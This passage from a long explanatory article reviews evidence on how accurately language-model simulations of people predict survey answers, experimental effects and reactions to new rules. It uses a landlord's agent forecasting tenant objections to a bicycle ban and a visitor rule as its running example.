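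Timing also mattered. Park and colleagues scored most forecasts against answers that people gave in the same round as the survey answers the model had read. If someone was gloomy that day, both sets of answers might show it. Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% when they scored the forecasts against answers from two weeks later. Peng and colleagues' study left two to five months between the personal data and the new answers.

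Park and two of his co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations like these. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but outsiders can't check the interviews, which remain private. Peng and colleagues have published their data.

The comparison suggests that the landlord should collect information closely related to the decision. Knowing how each tenant reacted when the landlord banned prams from the hallway would probably help the agent more than knowing the tenant's life story.

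### Variance compression

Simulated people usually differ from one another less than real people do, which researchers call variance compression. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's for 154 of 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that survey answers simulated from demographics varied 70% as much as real ones, and those simulated from interviews and survey answers varied 87% as much. Variance compression hasn't consistently decreased as models have improved, since answers simulated from demographics with the older GPT-4o varied 94% as much as real ones.

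If a forecaster gives only its best guess for each person, such as guessing that all 200 tenants will accept, its guesses will inevitably vary less than people's real answers. The conventional model in Park and colleagues' study had no built-in assumption that people are alike, yet its answers varied only 85% as much as real ones. By that standard, 87% is about right for a good forecaster's best guesses, and 70% is too low.

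The agent can avoid this part of the problem by adding up probabilities instead of best guesses. But simulated people also tend to be too consistent. In Park and colleagues' study, the correlations between survey answers were 1.74 times as strong in the best simulations as among real people. A simulated tenant who dislikes one rule may therefore dislike all of them, even though many real tenants would object to one and welcome another.

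### Stereotyping

A twin stereotypes when it gives the answer the model would expect from someone of that age, sex, race and politics, even though the person's own data point to a different one. Peng and colleagues tested for this by measuring distances between answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The full twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of twins based only on demographics, but by 0.252 from the real people's. They conclude that the twins relied heavily on demographics.

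This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Two forecasts of the same person will often be closer to each other than to the outcome, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither forecaster could foresee. Submissions to the Fragile Families Challenge were also closer to each other than to the outcomes, and it would be wrong to call that stereotyping. The 500 answers added almost nothing to the twins' accuracy, which is better evidence that the twins made little use of information specific to each person.

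Park and colleagues counted exact matches instead. When the model had only a short paragraph each person wrote about themselves, its answers matched the demographic forecast 75% of the time and the person's own answers 60% of the time. When it had interviews and survey answers, it matched the demographic forecast 69% of the time and the person's own answers 73% of the time. With this added information, the model was right in 64% of the cases where it departed from the demographic forecast, so most of these departures were improvements.

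Accuracy can also differ between groups. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points when predictions used demographics and 2.7 points when they used interviews and survey answers. The gap in people's own consistency was 3.5 points, so the 2.7-point gap may exist only because some groups' answers are less stable.

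### Hyper-rationality

Hyper-rationality means that simulated people choose more rationally, or know more, than real people do. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of this by comparing the predictions of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with a large record of people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to the choices with the highest average payoff than to the choices people made. However, the models' explanations of other people's choices closely matched humans' own explanations, because humans also tend to assume that others act rationally.

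All of those models are now old, but later studies found similar errors in digital twins of real people. Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10% of people gave the right answer, 54, compared with 98.8% of their twins. They also asked about a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did.

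Peng and colleagues found the same tendency in their new studies. People often stick with a preselected option. The twins didn't show this bias in a new experiment, but they showed it strongly in a famous one, probably because the result was in the model's training data. A test that uses only well-known experiments could therefore make a model seem to understand human irrationality when it is only reproducing published results.

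Park and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 made simulated participants hyper-rational in the economic games. For each game, they identified the choice that would earn a participant the most and measured how much further the simulated average leaned towards it than the real average did. On a scale from 0 to 1, this excess was 0.042 when the model was given demographics and 0.043 when it was given interviews and survey answers. When people played a second time, their own choices leaned 0.013 further than they had the first time. Training a smaller model on other participants' choices didn't remove the excess either.

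"Hyper-rational" describes only some of these errors. When people put money into the common pot, each dollar returned only 50 cents to the person who gave it. The best-informed simulations contributed 56% of their money, compared with 74% for real people, so the simulations were more self-interested in this game. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the second player decides how much to return. Each dollar sent earned the sender about $1.41 on average, so the most profitable choice was to send everything. People sent 68%, but the simulations sent only 52%. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, 64% of people cooperated, compared with 98% of the simulations based on demographics.

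With no information about the person, the model sent half its money, contributed half and always cooperated. Most of the simulations stayed close to those choices, although interviews and survey answers brought cooperation down to a realistic 70%. The main problem in these games seems to be that personal data don't move the model far enough from its default answers. Hyper-rationality better describes its errors on questions with a right answer.

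An agent with this bias might expect tenants to read the whole notice, see that bicycles block the fire escape, and accept the ban, but some will read only the heading and complain.

### Five experiments with the same people

Park and colleagues also tested whether the simulations respond to an intervention as people do. For each of five published experiments, they assigned each participant at random to one version and gave that person's simulation the same version. In one experiment, participants read about a nursing-home employee who switched patients' medication either deliberately or by accident. The others concerned the fairness of a decision, intervening in friends' quarrels, harming a stranger for money, and how power affects trust.

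The researchers measured each effect as the difference between the two versions' average responses, divided by the standard deviation of responses. The simulations based on interviews and survey answers exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and those based on demographics by a factor of 8.2. Variance compression accounted for about 37% of the exaggeration in the interview and survey simulations, because dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes an effect look larger. The rest arose because the simulations overstated the difference between the average responses.

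A researcher who relied on such forecasts to plan an experiment would recruit far too few people. Reliably detecting the effect of power on trust would require 145 people in each group, but the simulated effect implies that eight would be enough.

The simulations were better at predicting which effects were larger. Across the five experiments, the simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, although with so few experiments the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.22. In the experiment on harming a stranger, the real effect was close to zero. The simulations based on interviews and survey answers also found no significant effect, but those based on demographics wrongly found one.

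Five experiments are too few to settle how well models predict effects, and researchers have since used much larger archives. If the pattern holds for notices, the landlord could use simulated tenants to guess which of two wordings will annoy people less, but shouldn't trust the simulation's estimate of how many objections the better wording will prevent.

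## How well AI systems predict the effect of an action on a group

Before announcing the bicycle ban, the landlord's agent has to choose between a notice that explains the reason and one that doesn't. It can forecast how many objections each notice would draw, but the choice depends on the difference between the two forecasts.

### Close forecasts, wrong sign

Suppose again that 30 of the 200 tenants would object to the bare notice and 24 to the one with reasons. A simulation predicts 26 and 28. Each forecast is off by four tenants, or two percentage points, which is very good by current standards. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) found that when digital twins based on Claude Opus 4.6 answered three recent opinion polls, their results were off by 12 points on average. Yet the simulation predicts that giving reasons will add two objections,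 when it would actually prevent six, so the agent would send the worse notice.

A much less accurate simulation could have led to the right choice. If it had predicted 60 and 54, both forecasts would have been 30 tenants too high, but the difference would have been exactly right. The error in an effect is the error in one forecast minus the error in the other, so any error they share cancels out. If each forecast has a typical error of *σ*, and the two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error in the effect is:

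$$\sigma_{\text{effect}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

If each forecast is typically off by 12 points, the errors would need a correlation of about 0.97 to reduce the typical error in the effect to three points. That would still be as large as the effect of giving reasons. A correlation that high is possible, because a model that overestimates how irritable tenants are will presumably do so for either notice. Only a comparison with real experiments can show how often the errors cancel.

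### Seventy survey experiments

They seem to cancel fairly often in survey experiments. In a July 2026 *Nature* paper, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer collected 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They gave GPT-4 the material that the real participants had seen, along with profiles of imaginary participants (age, education, ethnicity, party and so on), and asked how each imaginary participant would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions.

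*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85 in a 2024 working-paper version of the study. The correlation was similarly high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered the results. GPT-4, now an old model, was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. Combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology.

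Bickley also notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters exaggerate effects too, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, an article about the study in the German newspaper taz. Correlation doesn't measure this exaggeration, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

The exaggeration matters a great deal to anyone who uses the raw numbers. Let *x* be a predicted effect and *y* the real one, and suppose the real effect is on average half of whatever the model predicts. Then the average of *xy* is half the average of *x*², and the mean squared error of the raw predictions is:

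$$E[(y-x)^2] = E[y^2] - 2E[xy] + E[x^2] = E[y^2]$$

A forecaster who always predicts no effect would have exactly the same error. If the correlation is 0.85, halving every prediction would remove about 72% of that error, so the predictions contain plenty of information, but only someone who knows how much to shrink them can use it.

No single correction works for every model. Park and colleagues' best simulations exaggerated effects about fivefold. Stronger models may need more correction than weaker ones. Ye and colleagues compared their specialised model, Chiron, with the smaller model they had adapted to make it and with three leading general-purpose models. On average, Chiron's predictions of effects were off by 0.22 standard deviations of people's responses, the smaller model's by 0.80, and the leading models' by between 1.25 and 3.90. These are the developers' own results, so some caution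 about Chiron's lead is reasonable, but they had no obvious reason to make the leading models look worse than the smaller one.

Much of this distortion probably comes from variance compression. In one experiment, each of the leading models produced the same answer for every simulated participant in a condition. All four general-purpose models still got the direction of the effect right 79% to 83% of the time. They did badly when an intervention had no detectable effect on people. Chiron correctly identified 14 such cases, while the others identified two to five.

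### Similar options and different audiences

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, very large experiments that compare many ways of influencing the same outcome. The correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The landlord's choice is more like a megastudy than like the archive of 70 experiments. A model can do well on a varied archive partly by distinguishing experiments with strong treatments from those with weak ones, but two notices about the same ban will be much more alike.

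A rough calculation shows that the better forecast is less likely to identify the better of two options when predicted effects vary less. If predicted and real effects follow a bell curve with correlation *r*, the option with the better forecast is actually better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. At a correlation of 0.85, that is 82%. If the predicted effects (after correcting for exaggeration) vary only half as much, while the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.63 and the probability to 72%.

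Predicting who will respond differently is harder than predicting the average effect. The reasons in the notice might reassure parents who worry about fire and annoy tenants who own bicycles. Researchers call it an interaction when one factor changes the effect of another. In the 2024 working paper, GPT-4's predictions of how effects varied with gender or ethnicity correlated only weakly with the real differences. *The AI interviewer* describes a separate study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An agent therefore has better grounds for choosing one notice for the whole building than for writing a different one for each kind of tenant.

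### Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate effects

A landlord with no experimental results might check a simulation by comparing its answers with real tenants' past answers. The climate study by Li and Ji suggests that a close match is a poor guide to how accurately a simulation predicts effects. The human data came from *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which compared 11 interventions with no intervention. One intervention told people that 99% of climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity, and another asked them to write a letter for a child to read in 25 years.

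Li and Ji's three language models, all small and now dated, nearly matched ordinary regression on individual answers but not on effects. The table shows the average error in predicting each country's effects, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Forecast | Belief in climate change | Support for policies | Trees planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 3.0 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.8 | 5.9 | 14.5 |
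| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 6.5 | 3.3 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 |

The regressions had an advantage because they were trained on data from people who had received each intervention, while the language models were given only its text. Without such data, a regression couldn't forecast the effect of a notice that nobody had sent before.

But the real gap may also be larger than the table suggests. Each condition had only about 80 people per country, and tree planting varied so much from person to person that chance alone would typically put a country's observed effect about five points from the true one. Much of the regression's seven-point error is therefore probably noise in the human data. This noise also makes one of Li and Ji's main results less certain, the rank correlation of 0.10 between the two kinds of error across countries. Chance partly determines which countries'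 effects look well predicted, so the true correlation could be somewhat stronger.

Their comparison of prompts is more convincing. They used only people who had received no intervention to find the prompt that gave the most realistic answers. That prompt showed the model how six similar people had answered. In the full experiment, it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error on the effects for tree planting rose from 8 points to 44, even though the six examples came from people in the same condition.

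Another prompt had the model work out a person's values and sense of obligation before predicting their answers. This barely made the answers more realistic, but it reduced the error in the predicted effects in eight of the nine combinations. Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two other climate experiments. Again, the prompt with the six examples gave the most realistic answers, while the one about values predicted the effects most accurately. In one of these experiments, the examples also improved the predicted effects, so choosing a prompt for its realism isn't always harmful, but in all three experiments it would have missed the best prompt for predicting effects.

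A simulation can also predict effects correctly without being realistic. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) had several older models repeat nine experiments about business decisions, such as how much stock to order. The models usually reproduced the direction of the human effect and whether it was statistically significant. For example, like people, they ordered more stock when they paid for it themselves up front than when customers paid in advance. But the spread of their responses often didn't match the spread of human responses. All nine experiments came from well-known papers, so the models may have learned some of the results in training.

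### Attitudes and actions

Two of the three models Li and Ji tested made their largest errors in predicting effects on tree planting, the only one of the three outcomes that required people to do something. The third, Claude 3 Haiku, did worst on beliefs. The models apparently overestimated how much people act on their opinions. The correlation between belief in climate change and trees planted was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, even though Li and Ji had asked about beliefs and actions separately.

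This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt about values raised that correlation to 0.75 and still produced the most accurate predictions of effects overall. Li and Ji also tried telling the model that behaviour often changes less, and more slowly, than opinions. The error on tree planting then fell by two points for one intervention, hardly changed for a second and rose by eight points for a third.

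They then edited the interventions to test whether GPT-4o-mini's predictions depended on the arguments. One edited text blamed global warming on natural cycles instead of human activity. The predicted effects on beliefs and policy support became less positive, as they should. The predicted effects on tree planting also changed, but not in a consistent direction across the edits.

In the building, tenants who read the reasons may agree that bicycles shouldn't block the stairs but still leave their own there because the cellar is inconvenient. A simulation with the same fault would overestimate how many of them would move their bicycles.

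### How people change their minds

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a smaller question. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, then simulated each person.

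When the models knew a person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no detectable bias in the average final opinion, because large individual errors in both directions cancelled out. GPT-5 Mini's average was the closest, but its prediction for each person was typically off by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. When the models had to guess the starting opinions from demographics and personality, all six got the final opinions wrong.

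The simulated people also changed their opinions more often than the real people, most of whom kept theirs, but they tended to change them by less. Both patterns can produce the same average change, but they have different consequences for the landlord. If every tenant becomes slightly more annoyed, perhaps nobody will object, whereas a few furious tenants certainly will.

Pohl and colleagues had each person rank three comments by how convincing they were, and the models' rankings had almost no correlation with the human ones. This is discouraging for an agent comparing wordings. The correlation was low partly because people disagreed so much that there was little common ranking to predict. Also, the comment that someone calls convincing isn't necessarily the one that changes their mind.

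Some participants saw a statement in favour of a universal basic income and others saw its opposite. Support fell by about the same amount in both groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. In Gemini 3 Flash's simulation, it fell by 0.54 points in one group and 0.05 in the other. An agent relying on that simulation would have concluded that the phrasing affected how much support fell, when it made no detectable difference among real people.

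### When the simulated people interact

So far, each simulated person has reacted alone. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) puts simulated people in groups and compares the results with published human experiments. In one game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point contributed gives every player 0.4 points, so contributing raises the group's total while lowering the contributor's own.

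People typically start this game by contributing about half their points, and ten rounds later they contribute about 15%. Eight of the 11 models that Bin Tareaf tested started close to the human level, but none of them ended close to it. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start. When a simple program contributed only if others did, its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much closer to what people do.

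Bin Tareaf then let players pay to take points away from one another. In the human experiment he used for comparison, this option raised contributions. In the simulations, it lowered contributions for four of the nine models he could compare. In the worst case, they fell by about half of each player's points. Contributions fell most for the models that punished most.

The models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the human result on punishment comes from a single experiment, so these findings don't establish how well current systems would do. They do show that a model can predict the first round accurately and still be wrong about whether a new rule helps. The tenants will have weeks to talk about the ban, so a simulation that predicts their first replies well could still be wrong about what happens once they start arguing with each other.

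### Using a predicted effect

An agent with 20 draft notices can reasonably use predicted effects to discard the ones that look worst. Li and Ji recommend this kind of screening, followed by a test on real people. The agent will sometimes discard a good draft, but that matters little if several good ones remain. In Ashokkumar and colleagues' study, human and model forecasts did better combined than separately, so the agent should also ask the landlord which drafts look promising.

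Decisions that depend on the size of an effect need better evidence. Suppose explaining the ban in person would take the landlord five evenings, which the landlord thinks is worthwhile if it prevents at least ten objections. The simulation predicts that it will prevent 12, but the real number is six if the simulation exaggerates effects twofold, and two or three if it exaggerates them fivefold. The landlord could find out more by visiting two or three staircases first and comparing them with the others.

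The experiments provide very little evidence about rare backlash. A landlord's explanation could calm ten tenants and provoke four, and its average effect would still look good. But if one of those four starts a petition, the landlord may regret sending it. Reliably detecting a rise in an extreme reaction from 1% to 2% of people takes about 2,300 people in each condition, while the 70 experiments in the *Nature* study averaged about 1,700 participants each across all their conditions combined. A model could therefore score very well on the whole archive and still be useless at predicting which notice will start a petition. Simulations of people are especially likely to miss such reactions, because most of the models in Pohl and colleagues' study produced too few extreme opinions.

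The evidence about behaviour outside surveys is mixed. In the 2024 working paper, GPT-4's predictions had a low correlation with the results of field experiments. *The AI interviewer* cites a more favourable study by Chen and colleagues, in which models predicted the outcomes of 276 economic field experiments with about 78% accuracy. The two results may be compatible, since a forecaster can often choose the right outcome without knowing how large the effect is. But the 78% figure is hard to judge without knowing how accurate it would be to always guess that the intervention works. If the landlord mainly wants a clear stairwell, the agent should not treat a fall in predicted objections as a forecast that people will move their bicycles. To find out, the landlord can count the bicycles before and after a trial on one staircase.

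## Whether a model of past behaviour carries over to new situations

A landlord's trial on one staircase is useful only if tenants on the other staircases respond in the same way. Any forecast from past behaviour needs a similar assumption, because the forecaster learns from one set of people and events and makes predictions about another. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which someone uses it.

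Suppose the agent's 12 replies were all about repairs, and the landlord now wants to stop tenants having overnight visitors during the week. Three kinds of shift could spoil a forecast:

- New people. Many tenants have moved out since the last notice, and most of the newcomers are students.
- New circumstances. The tenants are the same, but nobody has ever sent them a notice that restricts what they do at home.
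- A changed relation between circumstances and behaviour. The same tenants get another ordinary repair notice, but they respond differently because the landlord has since broken a promise.

An agent can adjust its forecast for a new group of people fairly easily if it has already seen enough people like them. Suppose 5% of families and 20% of students object to repair notices. If 80% of tenants live in families and 20% are students, 8% of tenants will object. If the mix changes to 40% families and 60% students, the agent can reweight the same two rates and get 14%.

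Reweighting can't help with new circumstances, because the record contains no visitor rules to weight more heavily. A changed relation is even harder to detect, because neither the notice nor the tenants look unusual until the replies arrive.

### The Lucas critique

A new rule can itself change how people behave. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that this undermined the way economists were using statistical models to evaluate policies. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, has four premises:

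1. People's habits are partly responses to the rules and conditions they live under.
2. The patterns in past data reflect those habits as they were under the old rules.
3. A new policy changes the rules or conditions that people were responding to.
4. People then adjust their habits.

It follows that a pattern measured under the old rules may fail under the new ones.

The classic example of a past pattern failing to carry over is the link between inflation and unemployment. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern depended partly on how fast people expected prices to rise. Once workers expect higher inflation, they ask for higher wages, and the higher inflation no longer creates jobs. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, although Keynesian economists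 disputed that this argument, known as the Lucas critique, explained it.

Tenants in the building may have accepted repair notices because they never read them, which is reasonable when notices only cover repairs. Suppose 20% of the 200 tenants read notices, and 40% of those who read about the visitor rule will object. If reading habits stay the same, the landlord will get 16 objections. If tenants tell each other about the rule and 80% read the notice, there will be 64, more than the 40 needed for a vote. Tenants might then keep reading notices, so the next repair notice could draw more objections too.

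Under the critique, some patterns can still hold after a rule changes. If the landlord starts printing notices on yellow paper, for example, the tenants have little reason to change their habits.

The usual solution is to model something more stable than habits, such as preferences. If the agent knew how much each tenant valued overnight visitors and how much trouble it was to object, it could work out how they would react to a new rule. But tenants' replies about repairs contain almost no information about how much they value visitors.

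A forecaster who knows people's preferences also needs to know what they expect. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites work showing that the method Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent proposed is open to the same critique. He suggests modelling the policymaker's choices too. Tenants who have watched their landlord become stricter for a year may have expected a visitor rule and already started looking for another flat. An agent that assumes the rule will surprise them would get their reactions wrong.

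A model could instead learn from many situations with different rules. With enough variety, it might infer how behaviour depends on the rules without anyone specifying people's preferences.

### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is the best-known attempt to do this. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. They described every experiment in words so one model could learn from all of them.

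They tested Centaur on people it had not been trained on, and then on experiments that differed from its training data in various ways. They scored it by the average Shannon surprise at people's actual responses, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
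| A new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A forecaster would score 0.44 by giving a probability of 64% to every choice people actually made, and 0.56 by giving 57%.

Centaur beat the other models in every row, but some of the tests were less novel than they sound. In the test with a new cover story, people chose between magic carpets instead of spaceships, but the underlying problem was the same. In the test with three options, people repeatedly chose among options with uncertain rewards. Centaur's training data already included similar experiments with two options and with more than three.

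Logical reasoning was further from the training data, and the score for it is harder to interpret. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. A forecaster who gave each answer a 20% chance would score 1.61. Centaur did better than Llama, but if all the responses were choices among five answers, it did no better than that forecaster. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six other kinds of experiment that were not in the training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

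Researchers at Zhejiang University suspected that Centaur relied on shortcuts. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*, they altered the test material in three ways. In one version, they deleted the task instructions and left only the text about the procedure. They concluded that Centaur had probably learned patterns in the answers rather than what the tasks required. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar concern.

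Such a shortcut could work because, in most of the tests, Centaur saw a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Someone who has picked the left-hand option nine times out of ten will probably pick it again, whatever the task is. An agent forecasting the response to a first visitor rule would have no such choices to rely on.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* notes that the Zhejiang study covered only four tasks and didn't address unfamiliar scenarios, and that Centaur still did best with the original text intact. Binz and colleagues had run simulations in which Centaur saw only its own earlier choices. In one game about exploring uncertain options, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. Centaur couldn't have got that result by copying a real person's last choice, although its training data included the game.

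Other critics object that Centaur recalls far more digits than a person could and reacts at superhuman speed (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*). A model can therefore fit people's choices in ordinary experiments without having learned the limits of human memory, which would matter in a more demanding experiment.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour and not of the mind, because it would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people. Its forecasts could still be accurate. But if Centaur contained the mechanisms that produce human choices, we would have good reason to expect it to work in new situations, because people would be using the same mechanisms there. Without that reason, only tests in new situations can show whether it works there.

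### Filling gaps and going beyond the data

Such tests can give very different results depending on which cases researchers hold back. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) studied a common method in which a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a regression uses those numbers to predict people's responses.

One study tested a model on descriptions of 777 diseases that people had rated for severity. When a random third of the diseases was held back, the predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of about 0.7. The predictions were badly wrong when the diseases held back were instead those with the highest or lowest ratings, and average trends came out reversed.

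With a random split, almost every held-back disease has similar diseases on both sides in the training data, so the method only has to fill gaps (interpolation). When the extremes are missing from the training data, it has to go beyond that data (extrapolation). Schlegelmilch and Dome illustrate the difference with an imaginary study of sleep loss. A method trained only on people with no or moderate sleep loss will predict that severe sleep loss has about the same effect as moderate, because moderate is the most similar case in its training data.

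The agent could make the same mistake. If between 2% and 12% of tenants objected to each past repair notice, a forecast that averages the most similar past cases cannot exceed 12%, or 24 objections. The agent would therefore rule out a vote on the visitor rule, however unpopular the rule was.

Schlegelmilch and Dome also showed that a good score on a random split can be misleading. They predicted people's brain activity during a task from prompts that gave only the trial number, such as "This is trial 1". The typical correlation was about 0.6, because neighbouring trials have similar activity. It fell to zero when the method had to extrapolate. In another experiment, the method predicted choices with about 72% accuracy but greatly exaggerated the difference between the two conditions, which was the original study's main finding.

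Holding back the most extreme outcomes is a harsh test, because removing cases according to their results would make even a correctly specified regression less accurate. But a model that had found the true relationship should still rank the cases roughly correctly. The reanalyses show that a random split can't detect such errors, but not that a current system would make them if someone asked it how tenants would take a visitor rule. They used small, old language models to produce the embeddings and didn't test any model's direct answers.

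### How new were Chiron's test experiments?

Chiron, a specialised model that Ye and colleagues released in November 2026, has some of the most impressive results on new experiments. Its data cover 36 domains, mostly questionnaires and personal writing, as well as 78 social science experiments. Ye and colleagues trained it on 63 of these experiments and tested it on the other 15. Its average error in predicting effect sizes was 82.2% to 94.3% lower than that of three leading general-purpose models.

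That comparison overstates the benefit of the training, because Chiron's error was 72% lower than that of the model it was built from. The figures also come from only 25 effects in eight studies.

All 78 experiments came from a collection of 156 studies that Cui, Li and Zhou drew from 50 articles for *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), which means many articles contributed several studies. Ye and colleagues kept all the conditions of a study in either the training or the test data, but didn't do the same for all the studies in an article. Judging by the study labels, eight of the 15 test experiments came from articles that also supplied training experiments. In one case, experiment 6a was in the test data and 6b was in the training data.

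Experiments in the same article often share a question, a scenario and a method, so success on experiment 6a after training on experiment 6b is weak evidence that a model carries over to new situations. The other seven test experiments came from four articles that were not in the training data. Separate results for those seven would be much more informative than the combined figures.

Chiron's predictions of individual answers give a clearer picture, because Ye and colleagues report them separately for familiar and less familiar questionnaires and texts:

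| Material in the test | Chiron | Best leading model | Chiron's starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 domains used to train its predictions | 52.2% | 42.5% | 38.9% |
| Four domains not used to train its predictions | 39.1% | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| SAPA-2022, one of those four | 34.3% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

Chiron beat the best of the leading models by almost 10 percentage points in domains covered by its prediction training, but by two points in the four domains that were new to that training. Three of those four had appeared in another part of its training, where it learned to estimate personality traits and interests. The fourth, a personality questionnaire called SAPA-2022, was absent from all of Chiron's training, and the lead there was 0.3 points, which chance could easily explain. The leading models were tested with their reasoning switched off, so the comparison may understate what they can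 do.

Still, Chiron beat its starting model by about five points on SAPA-2022, so some of the training carried over. It may have learned in general how much people vary, which would also help with effect sizes. But SAPA-2022 is much more like the personality questionnaires in Chiron's training than a visitor rule is like a repair notice.

### Leakage

A model can also do well on a test because its training data contained the answers, a problem known as leakage. The data may include the published article that reports an experiment's result, or a news story about it. Training on a near-copy of a test experiment has a similar effect.

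The articles in Cui and colleagues' collection date from 2015 to 2024, so recent models' training data could include text about any of them. Much the same is true of the leading models that Ye and colleagues tested, but those models still got the effect sizes badly wrong. Chiron's lead is therefore more likely to come from its extra training, which included experiments from the same articles as the test experiments.

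Researchers have several ways to check for leakage:

- They can use results that nobody had published when the model's training data ended, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did for some of their experiments.
- They can ask the model about the original article. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't give accurate information about the articles in their collection.
- They can compare results that were easy to find with results that were harder to find.
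- They can change the details of an experiment so that a memorised answer no longer fits.

Cui and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 did better on studies that were more likely to be in its training data. It reproduced 75.0% of the main effects from older studies and 68.2% of those from studies after 2022. It reproduced 73.5% for open-access articles and 65.1% for paywalled ones, and it did no better on highly cited articles than on others. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Cui and colleagues conclude that training-data leakage had no systematic influence.

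That conclusion is a little too strong. The gap between older and newer studies was 6.8 points, and given its p-value, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 15 points. The data are consistent with no leakage, but also with a moderate amount. Forecasts that a model makes before an experiment are more convincing, because its training data can't contain the result.

### What would count as real transfer

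Even without leakage, a new experiment can be very similar to old ones. Researchers should therefore hold back whole kinds of situation from training to test whether a model carries over to new ones. For Chiron, that would mean keeping all the studies from an article, and preferably all the studies on a topic, on the same side of the split between training and test data.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on the topic. In Cui and colleagues' study, GPT-4 reproduced 76.8% of the main effects that didn't involve race, but only 41.5% of those that did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduced 81.0% and 77.8%, respectively, so one model's weakness on a topic may not be shared by another.

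The cases held back for testing should include some with more extreme outcomes than any in the training data. Researchers should also check whether the model gets the important differences right, such as which of two rules people resent more, because the average score can be good even when the model has the order backwards. Schlegelmilch and Dome recommend writing down the expected pattern before seeing the data.

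A test addresses the Lucas critique only if it includes a change of rules. A property company with 50 buildings could run such a test, using buildings where the landlord had sent only repair notices and was about to introduce a first restriction, such as a visitor rule. The agent would see only each building's earlier record and commit to a forecast before the notice went out.

The company should check whether these forecasts are more accurate than simply using the average objection rate for first restrictions in its other buildings. If they aren't, what the agent has learned from the tenants' replies about repairs doesn't help it forecast how they will react to a restriction.

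## When people respond to the forecast or to the forecaster

The company can keep the agent's forecasts secret until the tenants have replied when it runs a test across 50 buildings, but in ordinary use the tenants may hear the forecasts first. If the landlord tells a residents' meeting that the software predicts a comfortable majority for the bicycle ban, some supporters may not bother to vote.

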